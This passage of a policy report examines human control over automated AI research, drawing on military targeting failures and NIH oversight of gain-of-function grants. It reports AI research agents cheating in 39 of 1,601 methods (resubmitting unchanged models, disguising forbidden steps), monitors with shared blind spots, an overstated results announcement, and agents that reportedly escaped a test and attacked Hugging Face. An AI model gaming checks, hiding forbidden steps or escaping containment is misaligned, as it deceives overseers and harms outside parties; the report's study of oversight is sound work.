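The arguments so far assume that the people who plan a strike use their own judgement. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. It describes "distributed agency", in which choices emerge from the interaction between people and AI systems and belong to neither alone. Under distributed agency, the decisions that distributed control spreads among people can shift to machines, even while every person keeps the same post and title.

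Several pressures can leave people with less control than the military account suggests. People tend to trust a system's output over their own reasoning, especially under stress, which is known as automation bias. Staff have more data than they can read, and commanders want to act at machine speed. Air defence operators may have only seconds to authorise fire. Bode warns that a person placed at the end of such a process may have no real control, and that focusing on this person draws attention away from earlier work such as preparing the data. Software can find patterns that no analyst would, but its output often lacks the context needed to understand what people are doing. In a large operation, one system's output may also become another's input. When something goes wrong, the last person in the process may be blamed for a decision they had little influence over.

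Dorsey and Bo's *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025) makes a similar case about the early stages of targeting, citing tools that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Regulators have largely left these tools alone because they count as mere aids to human decision-makers. Dorsey and Bo argue that the speed and scale of AI-enabled targeting, the systems' errors and the users' biases could together lead forces to violate the rule on precautions in attack. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that the standard of civilian protection may gradually fall as states substitute probabilities for legal assessment. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) raises the same concern about proportionality, where reliance on computational models may displace the judgement that the law requires.

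Later reviewers may catch the software's mistakes. According to an article in JUSTICE, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, Israeli staff use AI only to gather intelligence early in a target's life, after which people corroborate the facts and legal advisers review the attack. This is a sensible design, but a description of procedure doesn't show how long the reviewers take or how often they refuse. Corroboration also protects only against errors that the second source does not share. According to Sari, the Danish manual calls for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of each other. If one AI system has sorted and labelled all of them, they are less independent than they look.

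The size of the effect is much harder to establish than its existence. Bode's policy brief draws on earlier psychological research but presents no new measurements. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* cites reports from Gaza that suggest AI tools can worsen unlawful harm in some circumstances, such as when forces use them to speed up the targeting cycle and come to rely on unverified output. Such reports cannot show how often a reviewer would have decided differently without the software.

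### Two official inquiries

Investigations of failed strikes show more directly how a series of checks can break down. On 3 October 2015 a US AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz and killed 42 people. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, presented the military's findings that November, and US Central Command released a redacted report the following April. Afghan forces had asked for air support against a different building, an Afghan intelligence service compound that they believed insurgents were holding.

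The first check was the no-strike list, which included the hospital, but the crew did not have it with them. They had taken off 69 minutes early to help troops who were thought to be in combat, and had skipped the normal briefing. Electronic systems on board then failed, so headquarters could not see the aircraft's video or exchange electronic messages with it.

The second check was the target's location. The crew received the right coordinates, but they had left their planned orbit because they believed someone had fired a missile at them. From their new position, the sensors pointed to an open field. They looked for the nearest large building that fitted the description they had heard, and found the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its orbit and the sensors pointed to the correct compound, the crew still went by the description. The American commander on the ground could not see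 either building.

The crew gave headquarters the coordinates of the building a minute before firing on it. Staff there had access to the no-strike list, but nobody noticed that the coordinates matched an entry on it. MSF telephoned twelve minutes after the attack began. Headquarters staff took another seventeen minutes to realize the mistake, and by then the aircraft had stopped firing. The military took administrative or disciplinary action against 16 people, including a general, and brought no criminal charges.

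The early decision to protect the hospital was correct and up to date. It failed because it did not reach the crew, and because the people who did have the list had about a minute to use it.

The people involved in the Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021 had much more time. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and many Afghans at the airport. US forces expected another attack and had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla. They followed one by drone for about eight hours, then destroyed it with a missile. The strike killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his extended family, seven of them children.

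Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, presented his findings in November 2021. Surveillance was supposed to test whether the driver was a threat, but Said concluded that confirmation bias had led the team to interpret what it saw to fit what it already believed. In a last check for civilians, the team missed a child who was visible on the video near the car about two minutes before the launch. Said thought the child would have been easy to miss at the time. He also found breakdowns in communication. The assessment after the strike was slow to correct the error, and the Pentagon defended the attack until 17 September, a week after journalists had reconstructed Ahmadi's day.

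Said found no violation of the law of war. He recommended that someone in the room be assigned to challenge the prevailing interpretation, and that teams share information better. The Pentagon disciplined nobody. The checks in Kabul suffered a common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats several checks at once. The surveillance, the judgement of the threat and the decision to fire all relied on the belief that this was the bomber's car, so eight more hours of watching by the same people might not have helped.

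Both strikes followed shortened procedures, under a perceived threat, instead of deliberate targeting. They therefore show that an institution cannot claim the safeguards of its full process for work that goes through a shorter one, but not that the full process fails. The cases are also limited as evidence because, like CNA's casualty data, they show failures and not the disasters that the same checks prevented. In addition, the US military was investigating itself, and the independent international inquiry that MSF called for never took place.

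The bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 may have resulted from a failure of preparation, but too little is public to rely on the case as evidence. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, attribute the strike to US forces and count at least 157 dead, 120 of them schoolchildren. The Pentagon had issued no official statement by mid-July. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that internal US investigations found outdated data had led staff to mistake the school for a military base. The investigators reportedly blamed human error, not the technology. It remains unclear whether AI tools played any part.

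### Where states stand

Governments have not agreed on how much human control to require. In June 2026 the expert group at the UN talks was working on a draft that calls for an appropriate level of human judgement and control, and states that this does not imply constant direct control. Several delegations found the phrase too vague, and Sari observes that the draft does not specify which tasks people may hand over to a weapon. The draft also mentions "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which could mean that a person must make the assessment or only that a person must be accountable for it. The ICRC nevertheless considered the group's draft report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

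According to the Turkish outlet Anews, the member states at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva in November 2026, gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. They did not authorise negotiations on a binding treaty, which the UN Secretary-General had wanted concluded by the end of that year. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations at the General Assembly the month before. The military debate has therefore produced no agreed standard that another field could borrow.

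### Five conditions for an early decision

The objections and the failed strikes suggest a test. An early decision counts as control over a later effect only if it meets all five conditions below. None of the works discussed here sets out this test, which is this report's own synthesis.

1. The decision bounded this particular effect. The people who made it either examined the object in question, as staff do in deliberate targeting, or limited the possible outcomes so tightly that they could accept every one, as the ICRC demands. A kill box that may contain something nobody considered does not qualify.
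2. Its facts still hold. A headquarters may have moved out of the building since someone approved the attack. Somebody must have the task of finding out, and the approval should lapse if they do not.
3. Its limits reached whoever acted, in a form that the person or machine could apply. The no-strike list protected nobody in Kunduz while it was at headquarters and the crew was in the air.
4. Someone could later refuse, and had the time and information to do so. Headquarters in Kunduz had the information but only a minute. The F-16 pilot could abort but knew too little to have a reason.
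5. Someone answers for the whole. Separate responsibility for each stage is not enough, because every person may do a defensible job and the result may still be a disaster. Nor is it enough to blame the last person in the chain, who may have had the least choice.

The conditions apply to one decision and one effect at a time. The same approval may therefore give people control over one outcome but not another, and an organisation can't show that it meets the conditions by listing its committees. Meeting them also does not make a decision good, since people can fully control an unlawful attack.

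The Kabul strike is the hardest case for this test. The team had followed that particular car, its observations were recent, and it had hours to call off the attack. On a generous reading, the strike met the first four conditions and still killed ten civilians. The fourth condition therefore has to be stricter than it first appears. The person who can refuse needs some information that does not come from people who already share the same belief. Said's proposal for an appointed challenger would partly meet this requirement, though a challenger who watches the same video may make the same mistake.

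Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably find the test too lax. They want a person to approve each attack, outside a few defensive uses, while the fourth condition requires only that somebody be able to refuse. Their demand makes sense for attacks, which are irreversible and countable. Requiring approval for every step of automated research would stop the work, because agents take far more steps than people could approve. Most of those steps are harmless, and many are reversible. The case for advance approval is as strong as it is for weapons when a step can't be undone, as with an agent's actions on an outside system.

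## Listing who decides what in an automated research programme

Applying the five conditions to a research programme requires knowing which decisions shape it and who makes them, so the first practical step is to write the decisions down. The targeting cycle gives a workable order for doing this, because five of its stages have rough counterparts in research.

| Targeting | Research | What matches | What does not |
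|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Funding | People set the purpose and exclude whole classes of work before anyone considers a particular case. | A commander can describe the outcome wanted. A funder pays for a question that nobody can answer yet. |
| Target development | Scoping, which turns a funded question into specific tasks, measures and data | Specialists narrow a broad category to particular cases and check the facts behind each one. | A target exists before anyone examines it. People who scope a project can examine the planned test but not the finding. |
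| Rules of engagement | Standing limits on what agents may access, spend or use | People decide once about many later actions that they will not see. | Software can block a forbidden action outright. But a soldier who breaks the rules answers for it, and an agent cannot. |
| Positive identification | Review of a result | Someone examines the thing itself at a late stage and can still refuse. | A crew compares an object with a description on file. A reviewer has no description of the right answer and must judge whether the result is true. |
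| Assessment | Publication and follow-up | People learn what the work achieved and adjust the next round's objectives. | Assessment comes after the strike. Publication is itself an act that can do harm and is hard to take back. |

The last pair in the table fits worst. Most research does good or harm once other people rely on it, so publication is more like the strike than the assessment. Only the follow-up, when others try to repeat the work or find out what effects it had, resembles assessment. The table has no row for weaponeering, which means matching weapons to targets. Its counterpart is choosing a research method, which people increasingly leave to agents.

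For each decision, the list should name the person who made it and record what they had read, whether they could have refused, and when the decision lapses. Job titles are a poor guide, because many decisions are not part of anyone's job. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of automated red teaming, in which agents try to provoke a model into misbehaving. The agents decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, how to interpret the results and how to present them, although the work looks like plain execution. These decisions all affect whether people can trust the conclusion. The list needs an entry for every decision that people have left to an agent, including those they delegated without noticing.

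### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI models behave as their developers intend. The agents had to retrain small open models to reduce an unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. The researchers, from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and UC Berkeley, describe the set-up in enough detail to fill in most of the list.

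The researchers set the objectives. They picked ten widely studied failures that a deployed model might plausibly show. They allowed about 30 minutes of training on one GPU for each method, and up to 48 hours for each run.

They also did most of the scoping. For each failure they chose a model with room to improve and three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. Before admitting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. They fixed the measure of success as well. On each benchmark, with 1 as the perfect score,

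share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. This average is zero unless a method improves results on every benchmark, so an agent could not succeed by doing very well on only the easiest one.

The standing limits banned copying answers from Claude or any larger model, and using benchmark data in any form. A method also failed if it clearly lowered the model's scores for general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. File permissions prevented the agents from accessing the final test data.

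Within those limits, the agents chose the methods and the training data. Five of them worked in parallel on each failure. They read a literature survey that other agents had compiled, proposed a method and wrote the code. They built the data from templates, public datasets or the small model's own answers, and decided what to try next.

AI monitors rather than people approved the individual methods. Claude Opus 4.8 read the code before each training run and rejected anything that broke the rules, while another monitor checked that the agent's written description matched the code. After the runs, a scan of all 1,601 methods found cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden step. None of the 39 became a reported method.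 Like the monitor on Anthropic's internal platform, these checks were not gates.

The count of 39 is a minimum, since it includes only the cheating that the monitor noticed. The monitor and the research agents both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they may well have had the same blind spots, which could lead to a common-cause failure. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. It warns that future models may not do so.

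People designed the final tests, which were a benchmark that the agents never saw, a trial on larger models, and an automated audit called Petri. In Petri, an AI model (here Claude Sonnet 4.6) both invented situations to provoke the unwanted behaviour and judged the responses. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

Two of the study's experiments help show which human decisions mattered. In one, a team of agents worked on prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a document hijack a model, but had to improve results on only one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made the model worse on the second. In the other experiment, 30 runs started from a method proposed by an experienced human researcher and 30 started without one. The two groups did about equally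 well.

The choice of measures therefore shaped the outcome much more than a suggested method did, although the agents were free to abandon the suggestion. But Chen and colleagues could not easily predict how well gains on a given benchmark would carry over until they had run the experiment. They strongly influenced the results but lacked some of the foresight that control requires.

At the publication stage, Anthropic's announcement said that Claude found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities", but according to the paper's appendix, scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Every method passed because the check rejected only drops too large to be noise, which with these sample sizes meant roughly 11 to 13 points. However, a fall in all ten cases is unlikely to be noise. The check worked as its designers intended,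 but the announcement claimed more than the check could support. The paper is more careful, and its title is more modest than that of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

The list should be dated, because who decides what may change as automation advances. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage, similar to this study, in which people set the targets and judge what the evidence adds up to. At a later stage, they expect agents to invent the measures, propose the directions and increasingly assemble the overall case that a model is safe. People would then allocate resources and judge the results, as a funding body does with a grant. The list would still name people for funding and review, but it would name agents for scoping.

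### A finding that nobody can specify in advance

Chen and colleagues could define success beforehand because public benchmarks for these failures already existed, but most researchers cannot. Someone who funds a study of why models deceive their users does not know whether it will produce a harmless finding or a method for better deception. Funding the study is like approving a target set, because the approval covers a class of possible results and nobody has examined the one that will appear. In this respect, research is closer to dynamic than to deliberate targeting, so the F-16 mission, for which staff had studied the compound in advance, is a poor model for it.

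Some results are hard to test even after they exist. Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy when it has no clear criteria for judging the output, and argue that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Nobody can write a reliable test for such tasks before the work begins.

Even a good benchmark only approximates what people care about. Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from different points in the ranking for deception. On Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7, so the agents' progress from the middle to the top brought no measurable gain in safety. They compared only four methods for each of two failures, which is too few to tell how common this is.

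Early decisions in research therefore have to set limits that people can accept whatever the agents find, and someone has to decide again once there is a result to examine. A project that changes direction needs a new approval, since the old one covered a different question. Fast agents make this harder. Ekelhof warns that forces that run out of prepared targets may end up mainly reacting to events. A research group whose agents try 150 methods in two days can run out of carefully scoped questions just as quickly. After that, either the agents choose the next questions or people approve them in a hurry.

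Researchers have more time to decide than a pilot whose target may drive away within ten minutes, because a finding will still be there next week. Unless an agent has already acted on a surprising result, the institution can hold it until somebody has read it. The pressure to hurry comes mostly from competitors and deadlines, which managers can sometimes resist.

### Several institutions or one company

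An AI company may run every stage of its research itself, whereas in public science separate bodies usually run the different stages. A research council awards the money, a university employs the researchers and runs the ethics committee, a journal's editor and outside referees judge the paper, and other laboratories try to repeat the work.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues set Claude Sonnet 5 to fix the ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours the agent tried over 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Anthropic owned the research agent, the model it was retraining and the released model used for comparison. The company also says that the winning solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure, but outsiders cannot check this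 without access to that procedure. They can more easily check the work on small open models, because Anthropic has released the code.

The division matters most for the power to refuse. A referee loses nothing by rejecting a paper, whereas reviewers inside a company may share a manager, a deadline and an AI system with the people whose work they judge. But a journal cannot stop an experiment that has already happened, and hardly anyone in public science is responsible for the whole path from grant to use. A company can pass a limit from the first stage to the last in an afternoon and make one executive responsible for the outcome. NATO is closer to the company in this respect, because one chain of command runs most of the stages within limits that governments set.

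Outsiders also find it harder to see who decides what in a company. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes empirical evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

External review is a partial remedy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* examined a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR questioned the use of survey answers, which are hard to calibrate, and thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that research could speed up substantially before full automation. The review took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the report. But reviewing a company's assessment gives METR no power to stop the research, so the review belongs under follow-up on a list of who decides what.

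### Looking for missing controls

A list of decisions shows who made them, but it is less useful for spotting a decision that nobody made. Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum (2020), in *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose a grid for this purpose. Its columns are the periods before, during and after a weapon's deployment, and its rows are the technical system, the people who work with it, and the institutions that supervise them. The user writes the existing controls into the nine cells and looks for any left empty.

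Verdiesen and colleagues applied the grid to the Dutch armed forces and could fill every cell. Before deployment, for example, there are a mission mandate and rules of engagement, and afterwards a report on each use of a weapon goes through the military police to the public prosecutor. For fully autonomous weapons, two cells in the middle column were empty, because the operator has no continuing control over the weapon's specific actions and no independent institution supervises the weapon while it is in use.

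They also found a weak link between the last column and the first. Lessons from a mission's review often don't reach the next mandate, partly because a national government conducts the review while the UN or NATO writes the mandate. Public science can have the same problem when the body that learns of a failed project is not the one that awards the next grant.

Chen and colleagues' main experiments would fill the grid as follows.

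| | Before the runs | During the runs | After the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical system | Written briefing, computing budget, locked test data | Code monitor, automatic check for lost capabilities | Hidden benchmark, Petri audit, scan for cheating |
| People working with the agents | Choice of failures, models, benchmarks and rules | None described | Selection and reporting of methods |
| Supervising institution | None described | None described | Publication, with code that outsiders can rerun |

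An empty cell here means only that the source describes no control, and Anthropic may have controls it has not published. The grid also does not show how well any listed control works. Verdiesen and colleagues developed the grid from the literature and did not test whether filling a gap prevents failures.

The answer also depends on what counts as "during". Verdiesen and colleagues put the whole targeting process in the middle column, although most of it takes place before anyone launches a weapon. If "during" means a single 48-hour run, the cell is empty, because the agents go through their whole loop without waiting for a person. If it means the whole project, the cell is filled, because the researchers could change the rules between runs. The sensible choice is the shortest period in which an agent could do something irreversible. In these experiments a bad method usually wasted half an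 hour on one GPU, so the gap was probably tolerable, though the agents had internet access. The same gap would be a serious fault if an agent could change systems other people depend on.

### An invented programme

To compare what each stage can do, suppose that a company's agents deliver 400 results a week and that 5% of them, or 20, contain a serious error, meaning one that would change a decision based on the result. Five people review the results before anyone uses them. Each reviewer gets an equal share of 80 results a week, four of which contain serious errors, and does not know which four.

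These figures are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of any real company's error rate. The volume is plausible, since a single run in Chen and colleagues' study produced roughly 150 scored methods in at most two days. The imbalance between output and staff is also plausible. According to The Decoder, Anthropic sees itself on a path where people keep control of the direction while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

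The least realistic part is the assumption that errors are spread evenly and equally easy to spot. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to leave agents with the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect agents with the same weights and training data to produce more correlated work than human researchers do. Twenty wrong results caused by one faulty dataset would need a different kind of review from 20 unrelated slips, even though the error rate is 5% in both cases.

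## Control through funding and computing power

A funder can control research in five successive ways. It decides what kinds of work to call for, chooses among proposals, attaches terms to each award, requires reports, and can suspend or end its support. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the government's medical research, has used all five on experiments that could make dangerous pathogens worse. Two official audits from January 2023 traced what happened, providing unusually detailed evidence of how far funding decisions control what researchers do later.

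A funder can exclude a whole class of work before anyone applies. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. NIH identified 21 projects with experiments covered by the pause, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

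The other audit, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), comes from the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department. It describes how NIH chooses which projects to fund. Scientists, mostly from outside government, judge a proposal's merit, an advisory council reviews it again, and officials check the budget and the applicant's management. After an award, the grant's terms can set checkpoints within the project. When reviewers of a 2014 grant had unresolved concerns about its research on human subjects, NIH barred the recipient from drawing money for that part until officials confirmed the concerns were resolved.

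In an AI company, managers have the same powers through their allocation of computing power and staff. They set priorities, decide which teams get processors, give each run a budget, ask for progress reports and can take the processors back. In one respect, computing power gives them more control than money would, because a laboratory that loses a grant may carry on for a while with other funds, while agents stop as soon as they lose their processors. Staffing matters too, because a project with many processors and one part-time supervisor will produce a lot of results that nobody has time to read.

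### Who decides that a proposal needs a second look

In December 2017, HHS replaced the pause with a case-by-case review of proposals before funding. An agency such as NIH had to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a pathogen that was already likely to spread widely and cause serious illness, and that someone had made more transmissible or more harmful. A group of specialists from across the department then considered, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely.

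The group could only advise. The funding agency still decided whether to pay, wrote the terms and monitored the work, so control stayed with the body that wanted the research done. The group also saw only the proposals that agencies sent it. By September 2022 it had received three, all from the NIH institute for infectious diseases.

GAO found that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people would read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". HHS officials agreed that it was open to interpretation. NIH officials called the criteria clear, but their own infectious disease institute had told staff in extra guidance to err on the side of inclusion. Three referrals in almost five years could mean that such research is rare or that agencies missed some of it, and the department could not tell which. The group examined every proposal that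 reached it, but coverage (the share of items passing a gate that someone examines) was unknown for the proposals that should have reached it.

The group's membership was secret, partly because HHS staff had received threats over gain-of-function research. GAO therefore could not judge whether the members had the right expertise. HHS neither accepted nor rejected GAO's recommendations to define the phrase and publish more about the process.

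The review changed some research. The group judged one of the three proposals acceptable if the researchers took extra precautions, and NIH funded it only after they switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. In the other two cases, NIH added the terms the group had recommended. A funding review is most useful when it leads researchers to redesign an experiment before they start it, but three cases are too few to show how reliably this one did so.

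The review applied only to applications for HHS money, so it missed most privately funded work. White House officials could not tell GAO how much research of this kind was privately funded. A government that tried to control AI research through grants would miss even more, because companies pay for the largest programmes themselves.

### A condition to stop and notify

The 2014 grant, for research on bat coronaviruses, shows how a grant condition can fail. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, received the grant and passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In May 2016, after reading a progress report, NIH staff asked whether some of the work fell under the funding pause. EcoHealth replied that the modified viruses were very unlikely to be dangerous, and offered to stop the experiments and tell NIH if any virus grew faster than a set benchmark. NIH decided that the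 pause did not apply but made the offer a condition of the grant. In 2018 NIH decided that the grant did not need the new departmental review either, and the terms it set for the fifth year required EcoHealth to notify it immediately of any such growth.

This is a sensible way to fund research with an unknown outcome, because the funder can specify in advance a result that will halt the work and return the decision to a person. The weakness was that NIH depended on the recipient to recognise and report that result.

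EcoHealth's report on the fifth year was due in September 2019. HHS policy required staff to follow up within 30 days of a missed deadline, but NIH did not ask for the report until 23 July 2021 and received it on 3 August. NIH concluded from the report that a virus had passed the benchmark and that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately. By then the experiment was more than two years old. NIH told the auditors that it did not believe the work was connected to the virus that causes COVID-19.

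EcoHealth disputed most of this in a reply printed with the audit. It said it had uploaded the report in July 2019, but that NIH had just renewed the grant for five years and the online system then locked it out. It said NIH did not answer its questions. It also said it had described the same experiment in its April 2018 report and had discussed that report with NIH by telephone in July. It argued that NIH had misread the data, because the laboratory had measured viral genetic material, some of which comes from dead virus, and the difference between the viruses had disappeared by the end of the experiment.

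The HHS Office of Inspector General found a draft begun in July 2019 but no evidence that EcoHealth had reported a technical problem. NIH could not establish whether the two reports described the same experiment. The auditors did not judge the science. They agreed with NIH that an annual report is not immediate notification, but they found that NIH had never explained how or how quickly to notify it.

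The term failed as a control whichever side is right. If EcoHealth's account is accurate, NIH had the result in April 2018 and did not react to it, and also committed to five more years before it had the latest results. If NIH's account is accurate, EcoHealth missed or ignored the trigger and nobody noticed for two years. An approval is supposed to lapse unless somebody checks that the facts behind it still hold, but NIH renewed the grant without that check. A company could prevent this by setting its scheduling software to block processor access for any project with an overdue report.

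The problem was worse because NIH has no direct relationship with organisations that receive its money indirectly, so it could impose limits on the Wuhan institute only through EcoHealth. In November 2021 NIH asked for the laboratory notebooks behind the two reports. EcoHealth had a contractual right to inspect them and had met the institute's staff at least 20 times before the pandemic, but the institute did not respond to EcoHealth's request. EcoHealth pointed out that NIH had ended the funding 18 months earlier and that political tension had since cut off communication. A company that commissions research from a contractor's agents should therefore have the logs sent to it during the work, while it can still withhold funding or computing power.

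NIH also mishandled its power to end support. It stopped the money within a few days but took months to give the decision a proper legal basis. On 24 April 2020, it terminated the grant "for convenience", which is not a valid ground under federal rules, and did not tell EcoHealth how to appeal. In July, it withdrew the termination and suspended the grant instead, citing reports of biosafety problems in Wuhan. The suspension lasted more than two years, until NIH moved to cut the Wuhan institute out of the grant. NIH also awarded EcoHealth two new grants in 2020, one to study the risk of animal viruses spreading to people in Southeast Asia and one on Nipah virus in Bangladesh.

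### From case-by-case review to a ban

The US government has since moved towards prohibition. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). The order called for an end to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and for a suspension of such research elsewhere at least until a new policy was ready. Every life-science award was to carry new terms. An institution that broke them could lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the government could hold it responsible for a researcher's violation.

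The order came one day before a stricter review policy, written in 2024, was due to take effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that institutions had already prepared for that policy. The White House science office had 120 days, until early September 2025, to revise or replace it. That month Reason (2025) reported that no policy had appeared and that there were signs that NIH was still funding risky virus research. The science office approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. After a suspension is announced, someone still has to decide which projects it covers and when it ends.

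The current policy bans federal funding for biological-agent research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" certain dangerous outcomes and could seriously harm society. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that projects which might meet this definition can still get funding after further review, including by an independent government-wide body. Institutions must assess all their proposed and ongoing life-science research, not only work on listed pathogens.

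The word "achieves" improves on the 2017 wording because it covers results that nobody planned. "Substantial risk" leaves as much room for interpretation as "reasonably anticipated" did. The severe penalties give institutions a reason to look for problems, but may also make researchers slower to report borderline results. Infectious disease specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) object that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. It is too early to know who is right, since agencies have up to 120 days to write their guidance. On computer-based biology and AI, the policy only sets up a group to monitor developments, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports.

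### When there are too many proposals to read

Hardly any proposals reached the HHS group, but NIH's ordinary selection process has received too many. NIH had seen investigators submit large numbers of applications, some possibly written with AI, and one person had submitted more than 40 in a single round. In July 2025 the agency issued a notice, *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, that limits each principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project) to six applications per calendar year. Under the notice, NIH also will not treat an application substantially developed by AI as the applicant's own idea.

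Writing a proposal used to take weeks, which limited how many a committee received. AI removes that limit without giving the committee more time. If a committee can read 60 proposals properly and receives 240, its coverage falls to 25%. If its members skim all 240 instead, coverage still falls, but nobody records the drop.

A cap protects the reviewers' time but ignores quality, so it also turns away a productive scientist's seventh good idea. It works for NIH because investigators can be counted and cannot be copied. A company whose agents propose their own experiments could not cap proposals per agent in the same way, because it can run as many copies of an agent as its processors allow. It would have to base the cap on the people who sponsor the proposals, or accept only as many proposals as the committee can read. The second rule is safer, because under the first a few people could sponsor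 hundreds of proposals they had barely looked at.

### OpenAI's hold of August 2026

OpenAI has shown that a company can use computing power in this way to delay its own plans. On 18 August 2026, the company said it had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, and the process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

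The hold was a response to the incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI imposed the hold itself and lifted it itself on 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Holding back a run before it begins is the least disruptive form of control, because the company loses time but no results, and a single decision covers everything the agents would have done in the run. This decision came late, though, only after an attack on another company prompted it, and the party that made it had the most to gain from starting again.

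When NIH suspends a grant, it must state in the notice what the recipient has to correct. A company could improve its own holds by writing itself a similar notice each time it imposes one, naming the person who can lift the hold and the evidence that person must see. Outside auditors could later check the restart against the notice. Without it, they could not tell whether the company lifted the hold because the problem was solved or because the schedule was slipping.

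### What a budget can bound

A funder can decide the topic and scale of research, but it decides before any results exist. The five conditions require it to bound the effects of its decision, so it has to make sure that every possible outcome is tolerable. This is feasible for small experiments on weak models with no access to outside systems. A budget is much too loose a limit for an open-ended project on a powerful model, so the funder also needs to limit what the agents may do.

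The amount of computing power a project uses is an unreliable guide to its danger. The 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' study took about half an hour each to train, or roughly 800 processor-hours in total, not counting the computing power needed to run the research agents. A cluster of a thousand processors could supply that in under an hour, so a committee that examined only large requests would never have seen the project. This study was harmless, but one that trained models to deceive would need about as much computing power as one that trained them to be honest.

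In the invented programme, halving the agents' computing power would cut the weekly output from 400 results to 200 and, if the error rate stayed the same, the serious errors from 20 to 10. Each of the five reviewers would have 40 results to check instead of 80, and so twice as long for each. But the company would also lose 190 sound results a week.

Cutting selectively prevents far more errors for the same loss of results. Suppose one line of work produces 100 of the 400 results but 12 of the 20 errors. Ending it would leave 300 results with 8 errors, a rate of 2.7%. To make such a cut, the managers who allocate the processors must know which line is unreliable, and they can learn that only from people who have checked its earlier results.

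## Control through scoping and standing limits

Funding a question leaves open almost everything an agent will do to answer it. People can narrow this in two ways before the work starts. They can approve a plan for the particular project, much as military staff develop a single target from a broad category. The plan mostly affects whether anyone can trust the answer. People can also set standing limits that apply to every project, which mostly affect what the agent might damage while doing the work.

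### From a question to an approved plan

Suppose the company in the invented programme wants a small model to report honestly on its own work. The model claims to have finished 40% of the tasks that it cannot complete. The table shows a tight and a loose plan for an agent that has to lower this figure.

| Choice | Tight plan | Loose plan |
|---|---|---|
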